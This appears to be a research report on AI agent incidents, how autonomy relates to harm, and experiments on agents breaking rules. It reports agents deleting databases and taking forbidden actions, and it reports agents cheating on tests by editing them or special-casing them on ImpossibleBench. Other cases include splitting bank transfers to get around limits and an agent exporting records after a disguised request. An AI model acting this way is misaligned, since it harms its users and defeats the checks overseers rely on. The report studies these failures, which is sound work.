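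Changing the scorer can change average severity even if there are no new incidents. In June 2026 MIT said it would rescore the entire database with a different model and revised instructions. Rescoring every year together keeps the years comparable, but the near-doubling from 2023 to 2024 could still shrink or grow. Comparing old scores for 2024 with new scores for 2026 would be a mistake, because part of any difference would come from the change of model. In the study of posts on X, a new scorer would also affect the number of incidents, since a post counts as an incident only if the model scores it 5 or higher.

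## Incidents compared by level of autonomy

Yearly incident counts can't separate the effect of autonomy from everything else that changed between 2023 and 2026. Two studies from 2026 take a more direct approach, comparing failures by how much each system was doing by itself at the time. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents into low and high autonomy and described how the failures differed. Kumar and colleagues, who built the Agent Incident Registry, used four levels and recorded whether anyone suffered real harm. Correcting for how the cases became public removes most of the steep rise in harm with autonomy that appears in the registry.

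### Twelve kinds of failure

Wang and colleagues started with 3,754 records from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar repository of AI incidents and controversies. Neither repository records how autonomous a system was, so the team searched for 98 agent products by name, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". They checked the 950 candidates against news reports and dropped 255, for example because nobody had deployed the system or because it had caused no actual failure. This left 695 incidents. They also read a random 280 of the records the search had not selected and found that 23 qualified. At that rate the search missed about 230 incidents, so the 695 are roughly three quarters of those that qualified.

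The study defines agents broadly, including Bing's chatbot, Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot as well as coding agents. It classes an incident as low autonomy if the user took part in each of the system's actions. An incident is high autonomy if the system made and carried out decisions while people only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. The study classed 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high. Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents, and their agreement on the level of autonomy was 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

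They then grouped the failures into 12 kinds, or "modes", and one incident could belong to several. The percentages below are this report's own calculations from their counts. The counts themselves aren't directly comparable because the low group is nearly twice as large as the high group.

| Failure mode | Low autonomy (of 453) | High autonomy (of 242) |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
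| Unclear source of information | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| Limited visibility | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| Insufficient control | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| Going beyond the request | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| No timely intervention | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Attempt to stop or hand over fails | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| No effective repair | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
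| Behavior drifts over time | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
| Delegated authority spreads | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| Emotional or cognitive dependency | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

All 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a result of their method, because they developed the categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases. They also decline to draw conclusions from the size of the differences, since public reports are not a representative sample of failures.

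Systems went beyond what the user had asked for in 38% of incidents at both levels of autonomy. If autonomous agents were simply more disobedient, this share would probably be higher for them. The levels differ much more in "no timely intervention", the label for incidents in which someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. Of the 60 incidents with this label, 54 were at high autonomy. Some of this gap is unavoidable because a high-autonomy system is defined as one that acts without a person at every step. But high autonomy doesn't always lead to this label, since 188 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents did not receive it.

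Dependency has the opposite pattern, with only 5 of 54 cases at high autonomy. Most of the others involve people who became attached to a chatbot or relied on it for advice, including the Belgian man and Sewell Setzer. One of the five involves a driver who died in 2016 when his Tesla hit a truck while on Autopilot. The system was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. He had used it for months without trouble and had apparently stopped supervising it. Both the high-autonomy cases and the rest include at least one death.

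### What changes in a failure

Wang and colleagues compared the low- and high-autonomy incidents within each failure mode. Three of the differences relate to severity: how long people have to intervene, how far the harm spreads, and whether anyone can repair it.

An autonomous agent can leave people no time to intervene. A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after an attacker sent it a request worded as routine administration. The firm required no approval for the export, and its log recorded the operation only after the data had left. A low-autonomy product can also leave no time. Apple's AI sent a notification announcing the winner of a darts championship before the final had taken place. The notification appeared unprompted, so it is debatable whether the user was "involved", and the line between the two levels is not always obvious. But the false result did trivial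 harm, so having little time to intervene makes a failure severe only if the action itself can do serious damage.

High-autonomy failures can spread widely before anyone notices them. An agent from Lovable, a service for building apps, wrote a login check backwards, so it let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Low-autonomy failures can also reach strangers. NewsBreak, a news app, published an AI-written story about a murder that never happened, and the local police had to deny it publicly. Wide reach doesn't require autonomy, but autonomy lets a system take actions that affect strangers as well as misinform them.

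Autonomy seems most likely to make a failure worse by making it harder to repair. Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the result, but it returned after three days. This harmed him seriously and repeatedly, but a lasting correction was possible because the system was still producing the text that needed to change. An agent can destroy the means of recovery, as Antigravity did when it bypassed the Recycle Bin. The difference in the counts is small, though. No effective repair was possible in 8% of high-autonomy incidents and 5% of low-autonomy ones. Both figures could be too low, because coders could record this only if a news report mentioned the failed repair.

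### A third study, on stopping AI systems

A legal study appears to contradict the finding about time to intervene. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that someone or something stopped the system in 18% of incidents with non-agentic tools, 23% with systems that assist a human decision, and 32% with agentic systems. If autonomous systems are harder to interrupt, this share should fall as autonomy increases.

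Wang and colleagues ask whether anyone could have prevented a particular action from taking effect, while Perez counts anything that interrupted the system's deployment, including a company withdrawing its product or a regulator suspending a permit. For example, a regulator can take a whole fleet of driverless cars off the road after one hits someone, even though the passenger had no time to react. Of the 120 agentic incidents, 81 involve physical harm. The category includes driverless cars and patrolling robots, which regulators and owners can take out of service, and very few of the cases resemble a coding agent deleting a database.

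Another of Perez's results agrees with the finding about time. Perez classified the incidents in which a stop was possible in principle but unavailable by what was missing. For agentic systems it was usually the technology (30 of 35 cases), and for non-agentic systems it was usually the legal authority (467 of 538). So someone typically had the technical means to switch off a chatbot or a scoring algorithm but no power or duty to do so, while for an autonomous system there was often no mechanism that could have acted in time.

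These figures are fairly uncertain. The two language models that did the first round of coding agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it. The definition of a stop is also hard to apply consistently. For example, Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash counts as a stop, but a shopping mall's decision to withdraw its security robots, days after one ran into a child, does not.

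### Older chatbots and newer agents

Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so Wang and colleagues are partly comparing older systems with newer ones. Between 2016 and 2026, the period they cover, systems became much more capable, and their uses and the press coverage may also have changed.

Any of these changes could look like an effect of autonomy. For example, if journalists lost interest in minor failures as AI became familiar, the high-autonomy incidents would look worse even if autonomy made no difference. But if newer models make fewer serious mistakes, that improvement could hide some of the harm autonomy causes.

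Comparing incidents from the same year would help, and such a comparison could use exceptions to the overall pattern. The Tesla crash is an early high-autonomy case, and so is an Australian telephone company's software from 2018 or earlier that kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. But a driver-assistance system and a chatbot, both from 2016, differ not only in autonomy but in nearly every other way as well, and news reports seldom give enough detail to find closer matches.

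### Harm in the Agent Incident Registry

The registry covers events disclosed from 2022 to September 2026. Kumar and colleagues collected 602 candidates from sources such as incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and merged duplicates, which left 487 records. They included a record only if they could retrieve a source and quote a sentence that supported it. Their main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, which excludes self-driving cars and cases in which a person acted on an AI system's bad advice.

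Each record has one of four autonomy levels, based on the most independent action in the event:

- An *assistant* acts within an exchange that the user started. The Microsoft 365 Copilot email leak has this label.
- An *approval-gated copilot* needs explicit confirmation for a consequential step.
- A *semi-autonomous* system takes several consequential steps without approval, within a task that someone gave it. The Replit deletion is an example.
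- A *fully autonomous* system runs continuously with nobody checking its actions as it takes them, like a 2022 bot that chose and published its own social media posts.

Real harm occurred in 8% of the assistant records, 8% of the approval-gated ones, 24% of the semi-autonomous ones and 54% of the fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues deny that these figures show that autonomy makes agents more harmful. The registry lacks exposure figures and has no matched systems that differ only in autonomy. The 54% is a share of published records, not the probability that a fully autonomous agent will cause harm.

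There is also a more specific problem, which is that cases became public in different ways at different levels. The registry uses four classes:

- *In the wild*: someone observed a real attack or attempted attack.
- *Safety failure*: the system failed without any attacker.
- *Responsible disclosure*: a vulnerability became public through a report meant to get it fixed.
- *Research demonstration*: researchers showed that a failure was possible.

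In the full registry, 179 of the 202 events in the first two classes involved harm, compared with 5 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations. The share of harmful records at each level of autonomy therefore depends mainly on how many of the records come from researchers. Disclosures and demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 records for assistants and 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. From assistants to fully autonomous systems, the first two classes make up 8%, 8%, 31% and 56% of records at the four levels, very close to the shares with harm.

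### Correcting for how cases became public

One way to correct for this is to calculate what share of records would involve harm if every autonomy level had the same mix of classes. The calculation below is this report's own and uses the counts Kumar and colleagues publish. Each cell gives the number of records with real harm out of the total.

| How the case became public | All records | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
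|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 56 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure | 38 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure | 164 | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| Share with harm, as recorded | | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
| Share with harm, same mix | | 23% | 28% | 22% | 32% |

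For assistants, harm occurred in two thirds of the in-the-wild records, all of the safety failures, one in 57 of the disclosures and none of the demonstrations. Applying those rates to the common mix gives:

(2/3 × 56) + (4/4 × 38) + (1/57 × 164) + (0/19 × 78) ≈ 78

This is 78 harmful records out of 336, or 23%. The same steps for fully autonomous systems give:

(17/17 × 56) + (13/16 × 38) + (1/20 × 164) + (1/6 × 78) ≈ 108

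This is 32%. The gap between the lowest and highest autonomy levels falls from 46 percentage points to 9, and the shares no longer rise steadily with autonomy, because semi-autonomous systems now have the lowest share.

The remaining gap is too sensitive to individual records to mean much, because some cells contain only a few. The approval-gated figure of 28% comes entirely from two records, one representing 56 in-the-wild events and the other 38 safety failures. If the one harmless in-the-wild record for assistants had involved harm, their share would be 29% instead of 23%. A single research demonstration, in which an attacker's code ran on the computers of 16 people who had not consented, adds about 4 points to the figure for fully autonomous systems. Without that harm, their figure would be 28%, the same as for approval-gated systems.

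Kumar and colleagues made the same kind of correction for all 487 records, including self-driving cars and cases where the AI system did not act, and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. These shares are higher because the full registry has proportionally more in-the-wild events and safety failures, but they also don't rise steadily with autonomy.

### What the correction could hide

The correction could also remove a real effect. If fully autonomous agents do cause more trouble in ordinary use, they would have more in-the-wild events and safety failures on record, and the correction would remove that difference as if it were an accident of reporting. But if researchers just prefer to test assistants, perhaps because so many offices use them, the uncorrected figures exaggerate the effect of autonomy. The registry doesn't contain enough information to tell which explanation is right, and Kumar and colleagues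 say that comparing cases within a class is not a causal adjustment. The apparent evidence for an effect of autonomy disappears in the corrected shares, but an effect could still exist.

A few prolific publishers have a large influence on the results. Harm occurred in 24% of the 336 records. The figure rises to 31% without the records from Johann Rehberger's blog, none of which involved real harm, and to 40% without the ten largest sources. Both increases come from excluding sources and involve no difference in how agents behave.

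The safety failures are the closest match to misbehavior in the ordinary sense, because no attacker was involved. Harm occurred in all five safety failures recorded at the two lower levels of autonomy, in 16 of 17 for semi-autonomous systems, and in 13 of 16 for fully autonomous ones. The share involving harm therefore did not rise with autonomy. However, the shares would be high at every level if people rarely publicized failures that hurt nobody, so they are little guide to how dangerous the systems are.

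The registry is especially poor at showing whether human approval works. If an agent proposes ten destructive commands and its user refuses nine, the user has prevented nine tenths of the harm, but the refusals will probably never become public. If the tenth command deletes a database, the registry will contain one approval-gated case, with a harm rate of 100%. Records of agents with a very effective safeguard can therefore look as bad as records of agents without one.

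### Why a yes-or-no answer is not a severity score

Even if the rise from 8% to 54% were entirely real, it would not show that failures become more severe with autonomy, because the registry records only whether harm occurred. It counts the Replit deletion and a case in which Copilot returned private code and working passwords from its stored copies of web pages equally, however much damage each did. Kumar and colleagues had fields for reversibility and financial loss but could use neither, because too few sources gave that information.

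Researchers can grade severity when reports are detailed enough. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 failures of AI coding tools from user complaints on GitHub and scored each from 1 (negligible) to 5 (critical). They rated 326 of them, or 60%, as high or critical. Their sample includes only complaints serious enough to pass their screening, so the typical mistake by a coding agent is probably much milder. Like the scale Rabanser and colleagues use, theirs also includes fairly small harms in its top grade, such as a $2,400 cloud bill for a setup that should have cost about $30. Still, applying a scale like this to both low- and high-autonomy incidents would come much closer to showing whether severity rises with autonomy than a yes-or-no field does.

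Kumar and colleagues, who compiled the registry, also have a commercial interest in the subject. They work for the software company Anaconda, which announced in August that it had bought Enkrypt AI, a seller of AI security products whose website hosts the registry (Anaconda, 2026). They disclose that their employer sells agent security and that this could have affected which events they collected and how they labeled them. One curator assigned or settled every initial label, and the second reviewer could see those labels while checking them, so there is no independent measure of agreement. Anaconda benefits if autonomous agents look dangerous, so its employees' refusal to claim that autonomy has an effect is more credible because it goes against the company's interest.

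The Agent Incident Registry's website suggests that researchers could use the data to "measure trends", but the paper explicitly rules out using the records for causal claims about autonomy or for automated decisions about severity.

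## How much autonomy users grant to agents

Incident records do not include how much agents are used, so they cannot show whether harm per unit of use is rising. The companies that run the models hold most of the missing data, but not all of it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers actions that Claude models took for thousands of customers through the company's API, which customers' software uses to call a model. Anthropic cannot reliably group those actions into sessions, and it knows little about the systems its customers build around the models. A customer knows whether a table its agent deleted mattered, but not how often other customers' agents delete tables. Calculating a harm rate would require both the model company's and the customer's records of the same runs.

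Whether harm appears to be rising also depends on whether it is counted per action or per session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical session with the coding agent Claude Code has about four turns of around ten actions each, or about 40 actions. If one action in a million destroyed something important, this would happen in about one session in 25,000. If sessions grew to 400 actions, it would happen in about one in 2,500, a tenfold increase with no change in the rate per action.

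There is little independent evidence on how much autonomy users grant to agents. Anthropic cites a survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues (2025), which found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people. Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected real coding sessions from open-source developers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a usage study from OpenAI, summarizes that work as showing varied use with a lot of correction by users. Both results suggest that people were still closely involved, although a survey from 2025 is already old for this subject. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes how to score an agent's impact and oversight from the code that runs it, without usage data. This could show outsiders how much autonomy a particular agent has, but not how often people use it.

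### How Anthropic sampled and scored agents' actions

Anthropic's February 2026 study draws on two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API, where a tool call is a single action such as running a command or sending a message. Claude read each call in context, judged whether a person was involved and whether the action could be undone, and scored its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means nothing bad would happen if the action went wrong, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. The second source is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions.

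Sampling by tool call gives more weight to agents that make many calls. An agent that makes a thousand small code edits counts a thousand times as much as one that makes a single payment, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls. The percentages therefore describe calls, and could be quite different for agents or customers.

The labels are also uncertain, despite the large sample. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying data by hand, though they validated the labels against internal data where they could. Claude could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and Anthropic believes many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

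### Longer turns and fewer approvals

A turn in Claude Code begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. By this measure, autonomy increased for only a very small share of use. The longest turns have shortened somewhat since mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and newcomers give the agent less freedom. Turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do more unsupervised work in less time.

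The approval figures come from many more sessions. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

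That is plausible for most coding work, where a mistake can go uncorrected for a minute without much harm, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose database was deleted in about nine seconds.

The rise in automatic approval may also partly reflect who keeps using the product. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start. If so, experience changed their habits less than it appears.

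A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the API tool calls. This is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes mistakenly labeled a call as having human involvement, for example when an agent was only moderating a message that a person had written. Human involvement was lower for highly complex goals (67% of calls) than for the simplest ones (87%). Long tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve each one, so people may be checking agents least on the tasks that give them the most opportunities to go wrong.

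### Risk scores and irreversible actions

Anthropic grouped similar tool calls into clusters and compared their average risk and autonomy. Most clusters had low risk, while autonomy varied much more. Only a few combined high risk with high autonomy. Of the five examples of highly autonomous work that Anthropic lists, four have an average risk of 2.2 or less, including automated system checks and meeting reminders. The main exception in its examples is a cluster in which agents hid password-stealing code inside ordinary software, with a risk of 6.0 and an autonomy of 8.0. That cluster may well consist of tests.

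People seem to grant autonomy mostly where little can go wrong. This is good for users, but it makes the effect of autonomy harder to measure. If the most autonomous agents mostly send reminders, their average failure will be mild, even if the same autonomy would be dangerous in an agent working on a live database.

An average risk score can also hide a rare, high-risk action. If 999 actions in a cluster have a risk of 3 and one has a risk of 10, the average is 3.007. Anthropic's cluster for deploying fixes to live web applications has an average risk of 3.6, but readers can't tell from that average whether any of those agents could have deleted a production database. Anthropic also leaves out clusters with too few calls or customers, which protects privacy but could remove unusual and dangerous uses.

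Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a product whose agents take a million actions a month would have 8,000 irreversible ones, and if it grew to ten million actions a month, it would have 80,000. Most would be harmless, such as emailing a customer at the user's request. But if one irreversible action in 10,000 is a grave mistake, the expected number of grave mistakes would rise from about one a month to eight, even though agents are no more dangerous per action. If the share of irreversible actions also fell by half, to 0.4%, there would still be 40,000 a month, five times as many as at the start.

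Growth on this scale is realistic. Johnston and colleagues report that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. Claude Code's user base doubled in about six weeks, during the same winter that reports on X of AI misbehavior rose almost fivefold. Growing use could explain much of that rise, although neither company's figures cover exactly the same months and products as the reports.

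Anthropic does not report the share of irreversible actions that nobody supervised, which would be the most useful number. If people supervised irreversible actions as often as other actions, about 2,200 of the 8,000 irreversible actions in every million (27%) would have had no person involved. The true number could be close to zero if people check irreversible actions carefully, or several times higher than 2,200 if they don't.

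It can also be hard to judge from an action alone whether it can be reversed. A model reading the PocketOS agent's conversation could have assumed, as the agent did, that only a test setup was at risk, and the conversation would not have shown that the hosting company kept disaster backups.

### Where use grew in 2026

The number of Codex users doesn't show how unevenly they use agents. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. The heaviest 1% had recently averaged at least 71 agent-hours a day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. Outside OpenAI, roughly two thirds of Codex users never ran two agents at once in the week Johnston and colleagues examined, but daily runtime at the 99th percentile had grown by about 25% for business accounts and 50% for personal ones. As with the longest Claude Code turns, the increase was clearest among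 a small group of heavy users.

The people using agents have changed as well. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of non-developers using Codex on personal accounts rose 137-fold after August 2025. Many probably know about as much programming as Tassos M, the photographer whose drive Antigravity erased, and would struggle to judge whether a deletion command is safe.

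Agents are also doing more work close to live systems. In roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, the share spent deploying, configuring, monitoring or otherwise operating software grew from 14% to 21%. Anthropic estimates that the value of the average session rose by 27%, based on what freelancers charge for similar work. Both changes fit the idea that people are giving agents more important jobs, although a session's value doesn't measure the damage it could do. More important jobs could make the average failure worse even if failures become rarer.

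People made about 70% of the planning decisions in these sessions and 20% of the decisions about execution, such as which commands to run. Most users chose the goal and left the method to Claude. The database deletions at Replit and PocketOS were failures of method, since neither customer had asked for them. The study excludes the most autonomous use, sessions that run without a person present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

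### What a human approval is worth

The share of actions users approve is a poor measure of how many they check. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably safe, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read plans much more closely than commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off entirely.

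In a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so real users may refuse more often. Still, a large part of the 73% human involvement in the earlier study could be people clicking "yes".

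In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team plans. In this mode, a second model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test. Auto mode gives the agent more autonomy but may also make it safer.

Anthropic has also published a rare comparison of the severity of harm in real use under manual approval and auto mode. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, scoring the harm in each from 0 to 10, where 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

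These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose each mode had ten seriously harmful sessions among 100,000, and the safety systems flagged 160 sessions in manual mode and 420 in auto mode, including all the harmful ones. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, as Anthropic reports, even though the two modes were equally safe. The users who chose auto mode may also have had different work or better backups. Anthropic was arguing for its own product and has not published the number of sessions behind either figure. The result is still some evidence that removing human approval does not always make failures worse.

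### What models could do with more autonomy

These figures all measure the autonomy that people grant. The usual measure of what models could handle is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model is expected to complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a person. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, added in August 2025, and nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, added that December. METR has seen no sign that the exponential growth in time horizons is slowing, but in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported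 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

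METR warns that these horizons measure how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the longest Claude Code turns, which lasted about 42 minutes, could each contain several hours of human work. Anthropic compared those turns with the five-hour horizon for Opus 4.5, but the gap does not show that people use only a small part of what models can do.

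Anthropic acknowledges the mismatch but still argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its better evidence is that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar arguments. All three companies sell agents and benefit if customers delegate more.

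Benchmarks may also exaggerate what agents can safely do in ordinary work, which is messier than a well-specified test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark estimates come from converting another capability index into METR's units, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

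OpenAI's figures on task length are easier to compare with METR's horizons because both measure a task by how long it would take a person. According to Johnston and colleagues, the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. A model estimated those hours, and the agents may not have finished the tasks or worked unsupervised. But people are trying to hand over much longer jobs as models improve. A time horizon does little to help them decide how closely to watch an agent, because leaving a program unfinished and erasing a database count equally as failures.

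## Experiments that change what an agent may do

Usage data may understate any effect of autonomy on harm, because people tend to grant autonomy where little can go wrong. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can give the same model the same task and change only its tools, its permissions or the limits it is shown. Any difference in results must then come from that change. Most of these experiments run in simulations without real consequences, on tasks designed to encourage rule-breaking. Their failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how often deployed agents fail, but the differences between conditions are good evidence about causes.

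### Limits that drop out of view

When Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails, she blamed an automatic summary that had left out her order to wait. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of failure by giving five models routine tasks in simulated workplaces, such as sorting a mailbox or coordinating a calendar. The agents could always finish these tasks by permitted means. The researchers varied whether the agent was under time pressure, whether it could still read its limits, and whether it had a working tool whose use would break them. They counted a run as a loss of control only if an unauthorized action changed something.

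| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits still visible | 0% | 9.33% |
| Limits missing from the summary | 0% | 55% |

Each cell covers 300 runs. The zeros were inevitable, since an agent can't take a forbidden action that the environment doesn't offer. In the other column, where the tool was available, hiding the limits made violations about six times as common. Time pressure mattered much less, raising the rate from 49% to 61% when the tool was available and the limits were hidden. One of the five models did slightly better under pressure.

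The team then tried ten new kinds of task with the limits missing, the tool available and the agents under pressure. Agents broke the limits in 62% of 250 runs, and in none when the researchers repeated the runs with the limits restored. In four of these tasks, the researchers also checked whether summarizing itself was the problem. Agents broke the limits in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none when it kept them. Yue's explanation is therefore plausible, and the remedy seems fairly simple, since software can store an agent's limits separately from the history it compresses.

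However, agents sometimes break limits they can still read. They did so in 28 of 300 runs in the first set of tasks, and Replit's agent did so when it deleted a database during a code freeze.

An agent that breaks a hidden rule is also more like an uninformed employee than a disobedient one, although a company would suffer the same damage from either. In one task, the summary dropped the requirement to wait for a manager's approval before restoring an older version of a live system, and the agent restored it without approval. Models differed widely in how cautious they were without the rule. In the ten new tasks, the most cautious model stayed within the omitted limits in 70% of runs and the least cautious in 8%.

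### Refusing in words and acting with tools

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared two models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, with and without tools in a simulated bank. The bank limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. Both models were already old by 2026. This table gives the share of runs in which a model with tools attempted or completed a prohibited transfer.

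| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requiring arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claiming administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Described as an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Yu and colleagues report that the violation rate rose from zero to as high as 85% across ten results once the models had tools. The rate without tools had to be zero, because a model without a transfer tool can't make a transfer.

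A fairer comparison is between what the models did with tools and what they wrote without them. Llama's text-only answers never recommended breaking the rules, while up to 18% of Mistral's did, depending on the kind of request. In one example, a model without tools refused to transfer $2,000 because of the limit, but with a working tool it responded to the same request by sending $1,000 twice. Access to tools may therefore change a model's decisions as well as giving those decisions consequences. If newer models behave similarly, a model's good record in conversation is weak evidence that it will be safe as an agent.

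Yu and colleagues also tried to separate attempts from effects. For requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of runs when the software blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% of runs when the software allowed them. They attribute this gap to the blocking, but the lower figure comes from the runs without blocking. Llama may have behaved differently in the two settings for some other reason. In the $2,000 example, it tried to send the whole amount at once when blocking was on and split the payment when blocking was off, even though it should have had the same information before its first action.

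Bouke's review, *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, cites a 2025 evaluation by Igor Ivanov in which one model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. The violation rate is 92% if every attempt counts and 12% if only successful attempts count. The first figure describes the agent's behavior, while the second also depends on how well its surroundings contained it.

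Incident reports rarely count blocked attempts, and most experiments don't either. Of the 102 evaluations Bouke audited, only 11 scored blocked attempts separately from successful ones.

### Giving an agent a way to stop

An agent that can't finish its task by permitted means can stop, ask for help or look for a way around the rules. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created this situation by altering the tests in two existing programming benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. A function that should return 4, for example, might have to return 5 to pass. Agents were told to follow the written task over the tests, so they could pass only by cheating. Some edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognized a test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

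GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on a set of realistic software tasks with contradictory tests. When researchers let agents end a run immediately by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's rate fell to 9%. The rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

The agents already had strict instructions about flawed tests, but the standard setup made them continue for a fixed number of turns and reported each failed submission to them. The flag gave them a working way to stop, which the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 lacked when its command to abandon a task failed. Some of the improvement may have occurred simply because agents that stopped could no longer cheat. Bouke adds that whether the option also changed how agents approached the task can't be determined from the published rates.

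Zhong and colleagues also tried other restrictions. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but agents also did worse on tasks they could have solved honestly. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that drop in performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but not from writing code that passed them by cheating. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on short, self-contained problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the realistic software tasks, so an instruction that works well in a small test may be much less effective in a large project. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, a small increase but one consistent with the idea that repeated failure encourages workarounds.

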